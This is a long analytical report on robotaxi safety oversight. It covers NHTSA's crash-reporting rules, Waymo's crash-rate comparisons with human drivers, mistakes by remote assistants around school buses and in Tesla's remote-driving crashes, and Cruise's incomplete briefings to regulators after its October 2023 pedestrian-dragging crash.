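The Alliance's best argument concerns cost. NHTSA assumes that each report takes two hours, for an industry total of 19,208 hours and about $2.4 million a year. That estimate is probably too low, because companies must also review crashes that turn out not to be reportable. Manufacturers received about 18,000 claims and notices a year under the older early-warning rules, and roughly half of new models now offer Level 2 steering. Even if the true cost were ten times NHTSA's estimate, it would average about $230,000 a year for each of the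 106 companies.

Its case for the five-second window is weaker. At 65 mph a car travels about 145 metres in five seconds and 870 metres in 30. If a Level 2 system drifted towards a barrier and the driver took control eight seconds before hitting it, the shorter window would exclude the crash. NHTSA kept the 30-second window to allow for handovers and for drivers who are confused about whether they or the car are in control. The choice makes little difference for a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, because its ADS is usually still engaged on impact.

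NHTSA also kept the Level 2 reports, which it said had informed many investigations. The Alliance called on the agency to use formal rulemaking for any permanent regime, and NHTSA's planned regulation would do that.

### Confidential crash narratives

Each report includes the company's own narrative of the crash. The company can ask NHTSA to treat three items as confidential business information: the narrative, the version of the automated system, and whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain.

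To withhold a narrative, the company puts brackets around the words it wants to hide and files a separate request explaining why. NHTSA keeps those words confidential until its lawyers rule on the request, so even a weak request can keep a description from the public until then. NHTSA sees the full text but cannot share the hidden parts with state governments.

Waymo and Zoox say they do not request confidentiality for their crash narratives. Tesla withheld its narratives until May 2026, including those for crashes that happened while a remote operator was in control.

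Consumer Reports argued that companies should "rarely, if ever" be able to keep the details of a crash on a public road confidential. This seems right for most crash narratives. How a company's software weighs sensor data may be a trade secret, but other people on the street could see which car hit which. In its rules, NHTSA already tells companies to bracket only the words that need protection.

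A published narrative can still be incomplete, because the company decides what to include. Cruise's reports on its October 2023 crash, for example, were incomplete.

### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo publishes the mileage that the federal data lack, and updates the crash rates on its safety website in line with the federal reporting schedule. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven about 271 million "rider-only" miles (those without a test driver). Phoenix accounted for 92 million, the San Francisco Bay Area for 82 million, Los Angeles for 67 million, and Austin and Atlanta for the rest, according to Waymo.

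Waymo compares its crashes with a human benchmark, an estimate of how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. To calculate it, researchers divide the number of human crashes by the miles humans drove, then multiply the result by the miles Waymo drove. The location matters because a mile in central San Francisco carries different risks from a mile on a rural road.

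Waymo reported 841 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, a reduction of 82%. It also had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. These figures count every crash regardless of who caused it.

The published reductions let us estimate the underlying crash counts. If 55 fewer serious crashes is a 95% reduction, the benchmark must be about 58 crashes and Waymo's count about three. The last three columns below come from similar calculations.

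| Outcome | Fewer crashes than the benchmark | Reduction | Human benchmark | Waymo crashes | 95% confidence interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 55 | 95% | About 58 | About 3 | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment | 357 | 82% | About 435 | About 78 | 78% to 86% |
| Any injury | 841 | 82% | About 1,026 | About 185 | 79% to 84% |

The confidence intervals show how much the reductions could be due to chance. A fleet that averages three serious crashes over this distance might easily have one or six, so the 95% reduction is the least precise of the three figures. The intervals are somewhat too narrow because they don't account for uncertainty in the human benchmark.

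Even the bottom of each range is a large improvement on human drivers. The trend also supports Waymo. In February 2026, Waymo was quoting 90% fewer serious crashes over 127 million miles. Later updates put the reduction at 92% over about 170 million miles (Waymo's figure) and 94% over more than 220 million (Waymo (2026)). If the benchmark rate stayed the same, each percentage works out to about three serious crashes. Waymo therefore seems to have added over 140 million miles with few or no new serious crashes, when average human drivers would have had about 30.

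Waymo's own researchers produce these comparisons. The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted an earlier version, which covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. Waymo reported 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and 96% fewer at intersections. Some of the research also involved the reinsurer Swiss Re.

### What could make the benchmark unfair

Human drivers do not report all their crashes to the police, whereas Waymo has to report even small ones to NHTSA. Comparing the two counts directly would make humans look safer than they are, so researchers can raise the human figure to account for unreported crashes.

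If a third of human drivers' injury crashes went unreported, there would be 150 actual crashes for every 100 in police records, and the researchers would multiply the human rate by 1.5. If Waymo's benchmark of about 1,026 injury crashes included such a correction, removing it would lower the benchmark to 684 and Waymo's reduction from 82% to 73%. The correction affects the size of Waymo's advantage, but Waymo would still have one without it. The correction should matter even less for serious injuries, because the police hear about most of those.

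Empty cars also complicate comparisons with human drivers. According to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt, so an empty robotaxi might have fewer injury crashes even if it collided just as often.

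Even if half of Waymo's miles were empty and every injury were to someone inside the robotaxi, filling the empty cars would double its injury crashes to about 370, which is still 64% below the benchmark. The real effect must be smaller, because many of the people hurt are pedestrians, cyclists or occupants of other cars.

The "average human driver" includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving cars with worn brakes. That average is a reasonable comparison for deciding whether robotaxis make streets safer than they are today. A sober, experienced driver in a new car would be harder to beat, and the published percentages do not show whether Waymo is safer than that driver, or by how much.

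Quartz (2026) reported two further limits that analysts have raised. Waymo drives only on urban roads it has already mapped, so the results may not apply elsewhere. The worst crashes are also so rare that even a large fleet produces little evidence about them.

### Outside checks and deaths

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, published its own comparison of Waymo and human crash rates. It covered about 50 million Waymo miles and 222 billion human miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

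The IIHS result is less favourable than Waymo's 82%, but the two do not conflict. IIHS counted crashes serious enough to report to the police, including many that hurt nobody, and it used older data. Its rate implies about 64 Waymo crashes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 76% for the reduction. The study is good evidence that Waymo's advantage is not only a result of its choice of method.

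Austin was the exception, with a higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The city still made up only 8% of Waymo's total miles by June 2026, and probably less of the miles that IIHS studied, so a handful of crashes could have produced this result. It would deserve more attention if it persisted in later data.

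There is much less evidence on deaths. Waymo's main figures combine fatal and serious-injury crashes in one category, which contains only about three crashes, so at most about three were fatal. The national rate is a little over one death per 100 million miles, or roughly three over the distance Waymo has driven. That rate includes fast rural roads, so the rate on city streets may be lower.

Waymo cannot yet show statistically that its cars cause fewer deaths, because the numbers are too small. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the national average would have about a one in twenty chance of driving as far without a death, so even if Waymo had had no deaths, that could have been chance. The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, since many of the same crashes cause both, but this is an inference from injury data.

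### Why a low crash rate does not measure human help

A remote assistant may have advised a car several times during a rider-only trip. Waymo's crash rate depends on its software, its remote staff, and where and when it chooses to operate.

If Waymo's cars had needed help as often as Cruise's did in 2023, about once every 4.5 miles, remote staff would have assisted them about 60 million times over 271 million miles. If they had needed it once every 500 miles, the total would be about 540,000. A count of three serious crashes is compatible with either total, so it doesn't show how often the cars needed help.

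A regulator deciding whether a fleet can grow has reason to ask how much its crash rate depends on human help, though passengers may care only about the combined result of the software and that help. A crash rate measured with about 43 vehicles per assistant on duty may not hold at 100 vehicles per assistant, unless the software needs proportionally less help or the help does little to prevent crashes.

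The companies say that remote help does little to prevent crashes. That may well be true, but a low crash rate cannot confirm it, because a fleet whose assistants prevented many collisions would also have a low rate. Waymo could test the claim by comparing its crash rates when assistants answered quickly with its rates when they answered slowly, after adjusting for traffic and weather.

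## Official investigations of mistakes by remote staff

In a few cases, federal investigators and crash reports have described what remote staff told driverless cars, which crash rates do not show. In one case, a remote assistant gave a Waymo car a wrong answer just before the car illegally passed a school bus.

### The Austin school bus, 12 January 2026

At about 7:55 am, a school bus was picking up children on East Oltorf Street, a road in Austin, Texas, with two lanes in each direction and no central divider. The bus had stopped with its red lights flashing and both stop arms (the folding stop signs on its side) extended. When a bus shows these signals, Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped.

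The NTSB used video to work out what happened next. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus, on the Waymo car's side of the road. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind it followed. In total, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, and none hit anyone.

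The NTSB published these facts on 3 March 2026 and labelled them preliminary. It has not yet determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Carnegie Mellon professor Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months from the start of the investigation in January. The headline of an article in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), credits the NTSB with a conclusion it has not reached.

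The preliminary facts show that the assistant's answer was wrong and that the car moved after receiving it, but not why the assistant made the mistake. They do not include how long the assistant looked, how clear the images were or what other replies the screen offered. The wording of the question may have contributed, because it combined two questions. An assistant would answer "No" if they did not recognise the vehicle as a school bus, or if they recognised the bus but missed its lights. The assistant might also have thought the signals were off after seeing other cars drive past, though this is speculation.

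The assistant was in the United States, so keeping the work in the country does not prevent this kind of mistake. One case is not enough to tell whether Waymo's American or Philippine staff make more of them.

On 17 February, five weeks after the Austin mistake, Waymo told Senator Markey that information about crashes and near misses involving remote staff was confidential. The NTSB made the mistake public two weeks later. Waymo may not have been free to discuss an open investigation, and might not count the event as a near miss, but its answer left Markey unaware of a directly relevant case.

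### The software defect behind the recall

Waymo cars had been passing stopped school buses for months before the Austin assistant's mistake, and Waymo traced many of the earlier incidents to its software. NHTSA opened its inquiry on 17 October 2025 after a news report from Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car came out of a side street on 22 September, stopped beside a stopped school bus, and then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off. It continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA thought similar earlier incidents were very likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

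Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the defect to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the ADS predicted what other road users were about to do. Waymo programs its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. After the release, a car that was correctly waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to clear the road, although the school bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

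Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and installed a correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The corrected software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which had already been corrected. It knew of no collisions linked to the defect, but of 12 traffic citations, all for events between 25 September and 14 November.

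That correction could not have prevented the assistant's mistake in January. The car on East Oltorf Street had stopped and waited for an answer, as its designers intended, rather than deciding by itself to get out of the bus's way.

Even so, human error was only part of what went wrong. In clear weather and daylight, the ADS could not tell whether a bus directly in front of it had its signals on. It then acted on the assistant's answer although the stop arms were still visible on the bus's cameras and, presumably, on the car's. Better recognition software would have made the question unnecessary, and a stricter rule for accepting answers might have kept the car stopped.

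NHTSA had asked about this possibility before the mistake. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, it told Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance around school buses and to provide the criteria that the ADS or a remote assistant used to decide whether a car could pass a bus. It also requested video of any remote assistance during the incidents and the time of each car's request for help.

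### Incidents after the fix

By late November 2025, Austin's school district had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. In an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at those times or planned to. According to Koopman, Waymo refused the district's request. He suggested that it could also have put test drivers in the cars or routed them away from buses that could be tracked online.

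The district told NHTSA that five incidents had occurred in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The update took twelve days to reach every car, so some of those incidents may have involved cars still running the old version, but that does not explain later ones. By January the district had counted about two dozen incidents, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). The NTSB mentions another on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route, but does not say whether a remote assistant took part. Audacy reported that the NTSB is also reviewing one from 25 March.

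On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its inquiry with a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, said the agency would assess whether the software fix was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix.

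The fix may have worked even though most incidents came after it, because the period after it was longer. Waymo's faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, from mid-September to 17 November, while a school year ending in late May would have had roughly 24 more weeks of classes. If the fix had halved the number of incidents per week, more than half of the year's total would still have come after it. The fleet was also growing, which would add incidents even if each car performed better.

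The number of later incidents still matters because Waymo had presented the defect as corrected. If NHTSA finds the same fault in them, the recall did not work. If it finds wrong answers from remote assistants or a different software problem, the original fix may have worked as designed without making the cars reliable around buses. NHTSA has not published how many incidents fall into each category. It withheld the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post about the filing.

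Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but a citation depends on somebody recording the event and deciding to issue one. Waymo's recall report describes an event on 22 September 2025 that the company's monitoring found but that led to no citation. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses are on the road.

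Waymo also maintains that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said so in January and noted that none of the incidents had involved a collision. But Koopman's rough calculation suggested that Waymo's cars break school bus laws perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. Austin's school district recorded thousands of violations that school year, nearly all by humans, but the city has vastly more human drivers. A fair comparison requires knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered. In its December letter, NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for each of its cars.

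### A remote assistant's role after a crash in Santa Monica

Eleven days after the Austin mistake, another remote assistant in Novi handled the aftermath of a crash. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. At about 8:30 am on 23 January, an empty Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a line of stopped traffic and hurried across the road between two vehicles. The Waymo car braked but hit her with its front right corner.

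The girl fell, then got up and walked to the kerb. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. The assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road, where it stayed until the police arrived. The girl reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

These facts do not indicate a mistake by the assistant. The assistant could not have prevented the crash, because the car had not sent a request for help and Waymo's staff do not watch its cars continuously. The staff contributed afterwards, when there was time for a person to call for help and look at the scene.

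Waymo says its cars pull over after a collision without waiting for a person, but this one stayed in the traffic lane until the assistant directed it to the kerb. The NTSB does not explain why, and there may have been a good reason to wait. Stopping first gave the assistant a chance to check where the child was before the car moved again, which is important if someone could be underneath.

The investigation may reveal more about how remote staff performed. NHTSA opened a separate inquiry and asked for the location of any remote assistance and the delay on the connection. Neither was among the details it requested for each incident in its December letter about school buses. The public copy of Waymo's response shows the questions but not the answers.

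### Tesla crashes under remote driving

Tesla's remote staff can make a different kind of mistake, because they sometimes steer the car themselves. In crash reports to NHTSA, the company has described three collisions during remote driving. In two of them, a safety monitor employed by Tesla was riding in the car.

| Crash | Why the car needed help | What the remote driver did | Speed | Reported harm |
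|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, July 2025 | The car had stopped at the side of a street and would not go forward | Took control, sped up, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence | 8 mph | Minor injuries to the safety monitor |
| Austin, January 2026 | The safety monitor asked for help with navigation | Took control of the stopped car, drove straight on and hit a construction barricade | 9 mph | Scrapes to the front left wing and tyre |
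| Houston, May 2026 | The car had stopped on a dead-end road | Drove onto a grassy slope while getting the car out, and hit a hidden tree stump | 2 mph | Property damage, no reported injury |

The details of the first crash come from Tesla's narrative, quoted in *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026). *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* reports the injury. The monitor did not go to hospital. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* pages reproduce the federal records of the other two crashes.

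All three cars had stopped before the remote driver moved them. Without intervention, a passenger might have been stuck for a while, but the car would not have hit the fence. The low speeds did not fully protect the safety monitor, and a pedestrian in front of the fence could have been badly hurt at 8 mph.

The records can mislead readers about who was driving. Platform Aeronaut's copy of the Houston report lists the ADS as "Verified Engaged", although a person was moving the car. The federal order covers crashes in which the ADS was active at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so the label does not mean that the software was steering on impact. In its narrative, Tesla calls the person a "remote assistance operator", a term that normally means someone who only gives advice. But Tesla also entered a code for remote operation in the form's driver-type field. Electrek found that Tesla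 had not used that code in any of its other 21 crash reports, so a search of that field would have missed both Austin crashes.

Three of Tesla's 22 reported crashes (14%) happened under remote driving. Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort, so it presumably accounts for far less than 14% of the company's miles. If so, the crash rate per mile is much higher under remote driving than when the software drives. Part of the difference may be because remote drivers take over cars that are already stuck in awkward places.

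### When a car can check the advice it receives

Companies have assured the public that a car will reject unsafe advice from a remote assistant. In the Austin school bus case, however, the car accepted an assistant's wrong answer. The Tesla crashes are not evidence for or against the assurance, because a remote driver steers the car directly instead of advising its software.

The assurance is strongest when an assistant suggests a path, because the car's sensors can directly detect an obstacle such as a cyclist. The ADS can then wait, even if the assistant believes the path is clear. The assistant's mistake could cause a collision only if the sensors or software also failed.

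The answer to a factual question is harder for the ADS to check because the ADS sends the question when its own evidence is unclear. If it could reliably detect that the bus's signals were on, it would not need to send the question. An answer that contradicts a weak guess could be a useful correction, so the ADS has little basis for rejecting it.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the ADS estimates a 60% chance that a bus has active signals, and assistants answer this kind of question correctly 99% of the time. In 1,000 such scenes, 600 buses have active signals, and assistants wrongly answer "No" for six of them. They correctly answer "No" for 396 of the other 400. After receiving a "No", the ADS should therefore put the chance of active signals at 6 in 402, or about 1.5%. Accepting the answer is reasonable, though it will sometimes be wrong.

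If the ADS starts out 99% sure that the signals are active, the same answer from the same assistant still leaves a 50% chance that they are, and a cautious car should stay where it is. The ADS can catch a wrong answer only when it was already nearly certain, and then it would have had little reason to ask.

These calculations also assume that the assistant and the software make mistakes independently. Sun glare or a badly placed truck could confuse both, because the assistant sees images from the car's own cameras. If assistants are right only 90% of the time in such scenes, the chance of active signals after a "No" rises from 1.5% to about 14%. A company that measures accuracy across all requests, including easy ones about whether a cabin is clean, could greatly overestimate how well its staff handle these scenes.

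A car acting on wrong information can still brake for anyone it detects. Waymo made this point in its recall report, noting that its sensors remained fully functional while the cars drove past school buses. This protection is valuable, but drivers must still stop for a school bus, partly because a child may step out from behind it too late for anyone to brake in time. The Santa Monica car detected a child who appeared between two vehicles, braked from just 17 mph and still hit her.

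Companies could treat a "No" about a school bus more cautiously than a "Yes", because a wrong "No" could kill a child and a wrong "Yes" causes only a short wait. A car could require a second assistant to confirm a "No", or keep checking for the stop arm after receiving one. It could also ask about the bus and its signals separately, so that a mistake about one does not hide the other. However, two assistants looking at the same poor image might make the same mistake, and asking twice would lengthen any backlog like the one during San Francisco's power cut.

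Waymo is working with the Austin school district to test how its cars respond to school buses' lighting patterns, School Bus Fleet reported. Better recognition would reduce how often the cars send questions to remote staff, which may do more good than checking the staff's answers.

### Why these cases do not give an error rate

Investigators learned of the Austin mistake largely because the city's school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing them illegally. Koopman noted that reports in Atlanta depend on somebody happening to see the car. If a remote assistant gave the same wrong answer in a city without bus cameras, and nobody was hurt, the only record might be in Waymo's logs.

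The known cases also over-represent dangerous mistakes. An assistant who wrongly tells a car that a bus's signals are on only makes the car wait, and police don't issue citations for that. Correct answers are even less likely to become known, including any that stopped a car from breaking the law.

The Austin case could therefore reflect very different error rates. One mistake would be an error rate of 2% if Waymo's assistants had answered 50 questions about school buses, but 0.002% if they had answered 50,000. There may also be other mistakes that investigators have not made public. The error rate behind Tesla's three crashes is unclear for the same reasons.

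Answers to NHTSA's December questions would let the agency calculate how often Waymo's cars illegally passed a stopped school bus when they met one, but would not directly give it the assistants' error rate. The agency asked when cars had requested help in the incidents that went wrong, but not how many times assistants correctly answered a question about a school bus.

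## What Cruise told regulators after the crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise briefed federal, state and city officials within a day of the worst crash in its history, but never volunteered that its car had dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet along a San Francisco street. More than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging before the briefings began.

The fullest account is the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise released and filed with the CPUC in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024). The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, wrote an annex on why the car behaved as it did. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two firms' timelines into one.

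### How the crash happened

At about 9:29 pm, an empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light at Fifth and Market Streets, in the lane nearest the kerb. A human-driven Nissan was beside it in the inner lane. The light turned green and both cars set off. A woman then stepped onto the crossing on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal.

The pedestrian took 2.6 seconds to walk across the Cruise car's lane. The ADS predicted that she would be out of the way in time, so the car kept accelerating, from 5.5 to 13.5 mph. Oncoming traffic then blocked her path and she stopped in front of the Nissan, which hit her at 21.7 mph without braking. The Nissan carried her on its bonnet and roof for about 1.7 seconds before she fell towards the Cruise car's lane, and the Nissan's driver fled.

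The ADS had been tracking the woman and the Nissan and had predicted paths for them that could collide, but it checked those paths only for conflicts with its own route. After the Nissan hit her, the ADS could no longer track her reliably. It detected something in the road ahead, treated it as a possible person and braked, but only a quarter of a second before impact. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its front left wheel and stopped.

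The Cruise car stayed still for about a twentieth of a second. It then moved again with the pedestrian underneath, reached 7.7 mph and stopped seven seconds later with a rear wheel on her legs.

Exponent found no broken part and no software fault. The car followed its programming but misidentified where it had hit the woman. The software was meant to make an emergency stop and keep the car still after a frontal collision with a person, but it could pull the car out of traffic first after a side collision. It distinguished between the two using the last tracked positions of nearby objects. The car's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car.

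A mapping error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pullover is supposed to end, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. With a correct map, it would probably have stayed where it was.

The car stopped the second time because the pedestrian's body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a vehicle malfunction. Without the slip, it might have continued for up to 100 feet looking for a place to stop. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the ADS briefly detected them but did not identify them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

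It is less clear whether the Cruise car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. In a statement released with the report, Cruise said its car "unavoidably struck her". A human driver probably could not have stopped, because she landed in the lane only 0.78 seconds before impact, and people need more than two seconds to react and brake. But Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had started braking by the moment she landed. The Nissan had hit her about two seconds earlier, so software that braked for a crash in the next lane could have stopped in time, although Exponent wrote in its summary that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even then. Koopman adds that the car may have broken a California rule about slowing for pedestrians, because it more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane.

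### What remote staff saw and could do

Cruise's remote assistants were contractors in Arizona. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) describes a job much like that of Waymo's assistants, with no remote driving or continuous monitoring. The Cruise car sent them a request after the crash but didn't wait for an answer.

Within seconds of the impact, the car sent Cruise's assistants in Arizona a three-second clip of the collision. The car had already begun to pull over when the clip appeared on their screens (Mathews, 2024, *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to*). The assistants had live video and sound within about five seconds, less than four seconds before the car's final stop. That gave them almost no chance of stopping the car, given that remote drivers in the English truck trial needed about six seconds to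 make a decision even when they had been watching all along.

Cruise's remote staff saw some of what happened. In interviews with Cruise on 10 and 12 October, one said they had seen the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and could "see and hear the bumps". Another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Koopman infers that the remote team seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. The interview notes don't fully establish this, because an assistant could have seen the car move without realising that the pedestrian was trapped beneath it. Even so, at least one person working for Cruise had seen the car's second movement more than six hours before the company's crisis team heard about it.

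The remote staff could have done more in the minutes after the crash. Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise called the emergency services, although the remote assistants knew the car had hit a pedestrian. A bystander called about two minutes after the crash. The remote staff seem to have described the crash as a "minor collision", and Cruise took two hours to give it the highest severity rating. The assistants were useful once emergency crews arrived, because the crews could speak to them through the car and tell them to keep it still during the rescue.

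Notes from a Cruise preparation meeting the next morning give another explanation for the pullover, that remote assistance had classed the collision as minor. This could not have been the reason, because the car moved off after a twentieth of a second, before anyone in Arizona could have classed the collision. On 16 October, Cruise told the DMV that the car had made the decision itself.

Koopman argues that after a crash that may involve a pedestrian, a car should wait for remote staff before moving, even if waiting blocks a lane. He suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pullover because the city kept complaining about stranded cars. If so, programming the car to keep traffic moving removed the few seconds in which a person could have helped.

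### Who knew about the dragging, and when

| Time | What happened at Cruise |
|---|---|
| 9:32 pm, 2 October | The car sends a 14-second video that ends before the dragging |
| 10:04 pm | Staff make a slower, 21-second version for the press |
| Soon after 10 pm | A contractor at the scene photographs a trail of blood leading to the car |
| 11:30 pm | Cruise raises the severity level and starts paging up to 200 more employees |
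| 12:53 am, 3 October | The company posts a press statement, unaware of the dragging |
| 2:14 am | The full 45-second video becomes available, but nobody receives an alert |
| 3:45 am | An engineer reports the dragging in a channel with 77 employees |
| 6:00 am | More than 100 people join a crisis meeting that discusses it |
| 6:28 am | Staff receive a link to the full video |
| 6:45 am | Senior leaders discuss the dragging and keep the press statement as it is |

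The engineer was Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, who worked out from the remote centre's technical data that the car had moved one or two car lengths with the woman underneath. Apart from the photographs, Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any employee had known this on the night of the crash. But two people remembered a discussion of the dragging in the overnight online "war room", though they could not say who had taken part.

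Cruise could have established the facts earlier. The contractor who took the photographs had noticed blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the car. A colleague told him to bring in his phone instead of posting the pictures to the usual channel, and the contractor thought this was to protect the woman's privacy. The pictures reached Cruise's incident database at 2:23 am. The full video had become available at 2:14 am, but the system did not alert staff until it had uploaded all of the car's data, four hours later.

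By the end of the 6:45 meeting, 109 named people and the occupants of five conference rooms had attended at least one discussion of the dragging. Some of those who briefed officials later that day, including chief legal officer Jeff Bleich and the head of global government affairs, say they still didn't know about it. But Wood, who did know, took part in all four video briefings.

### What Cruise told and showed each audience

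Cruise planned to give officials a general account of the crash, play the full video and answer any questions. Several employees told investigators that the video would "speak for itself". It had no sound, and the dragging was visible in one of its nine panes.

Cruise staff had also made shorter clips. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had himself cut a four-second clip that showed only the Nissan hitting the woman. Another lasted 12 seconds and ended before the Cruise car reached her. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that officials saw either clip.

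| Audience | First briefing | What Cruise said about the dragging | What Cruise showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Video call, about 10 am on 3 October | Nothing | The full video twice, with connection problems |
| NHTSA | Video call, 10:30 am | Nothing | Part of the full video, and a complete copy at 1:40 pm |
| DMV | Meeting and video call, 11:30 am | Nothing | Probably the full video, with connection problems, and a copy on 13 October |
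| CPUC | Telephone, about 12:30 pm | Nothing | No video until 19 October |
| City police, fire and transport officials | Video call, 3:30 pm | Confirmed it when they asked | The full video, without problems, as many as six times |
| Press | From the night of 2 October | Nothing until 24 October | The 21-second video, which ended around the moment of impact |

#### NHTSA

Cruise was waiting for questions, although NHTSA had already emailed some before the meeting. The agency had asked how the car moved "following impact" and whether its software or remote staff could tell that the pedestrian was trapped. At Cruise's preparatory meeting, the deputy general counsel, Alicia Fenrick, called the second movement the "biggest issue candidly", according to an employee's notes. The team chose the full video partly so that nobody could accuse it of "hiding the ball".

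Wood played the video from his home computer, and it kept freezing or going blank. He paused it after the impact to answer questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise told the officials what they had missed.

The questions NHTSA did ask may have made the misunderstanding worse. An official asked whether remote staff could detect that the woman was trapped, and then whether the sensors could. Wood answered yes to both, although Exponent later found that the ADS had not identified her under the car. Someone then said that moving a car with a person trapped under it would be the worst thing to do, though those present disagree about who said it first. The remark was probably about the rescue, but it could have left NHTSA thinking that the car had stayed still.

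A Cruise lawyer wrote afterwards that the meeting had gone "as well as it could", but that the video had cut out before the car moved again. He expected NHTSA to ask about the movement once it had the complete video. NHTSA found the dragging when it watched that video, and told Cruise on 13 October that it was concerned about the omission.

#### The California DMV

The DMV's officials say the video they saw ended at the car's first stop. Most of the Cruise staff at the meeting remember the full version playing, with interruptions, but one agrees with the DMV. The meeting's agenda linked to the 12-second clip. Cruise's security analysts found that Wood had the full video on his computer and had shared his screen for more than 20 minutes, but they couldn't determine which file he played. Wood said his media player's history listed only the full video.

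A later remark weakly supports Cruise's version. On 13 October, Cruise showed the DMV a nine-minute compilation from six cameras, without the low front views that showed the pullover most clearly. An official reportedly objected that this was not the video they had seen and asked for "the 9 camera view". The objection suggests the DMV had seen at least part of the full video ten days earlier, though not necessarily its ending. However, another agency had by then told the DMV about the second movement, and the official could have heard about the nine views elsewhere.

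Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played, or tried to play, the full video, but that the dispute was "beside the point" because nobody had told the DMV about the dragging. That seems right. Some officials may have looked away in shock when the Nissan hit the woman, and Bleich said he had been watching their reactions instead of the screen. Cruise could have avoided all of these problems by telling the officials about the dragging.

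The DMV also had no full written account of the crash. That morning, Cruise's head of government affairs had emailed the department's director a summary that left out the dragging. Cruise decided that it did not have to file the DMV's collision report, because it read the requirement as applying only to cars on testing permits and this one was operating under a deployment permit. California's 2026 rules now require collision reports under both types of permit.

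#### The CPUC and the city

Cruise called a CPUC analyst and told her only that the car had stopped immediately on impact and contacted remote assistance, according to the CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023). The Cruise employee who made the call says he offered to show her the video and she declined, but she says he never offered. Cruise's internal messages support his account, including one from 10 October, well before the CPUC complained. Either way, he was following talking points that did not mention the dragging.

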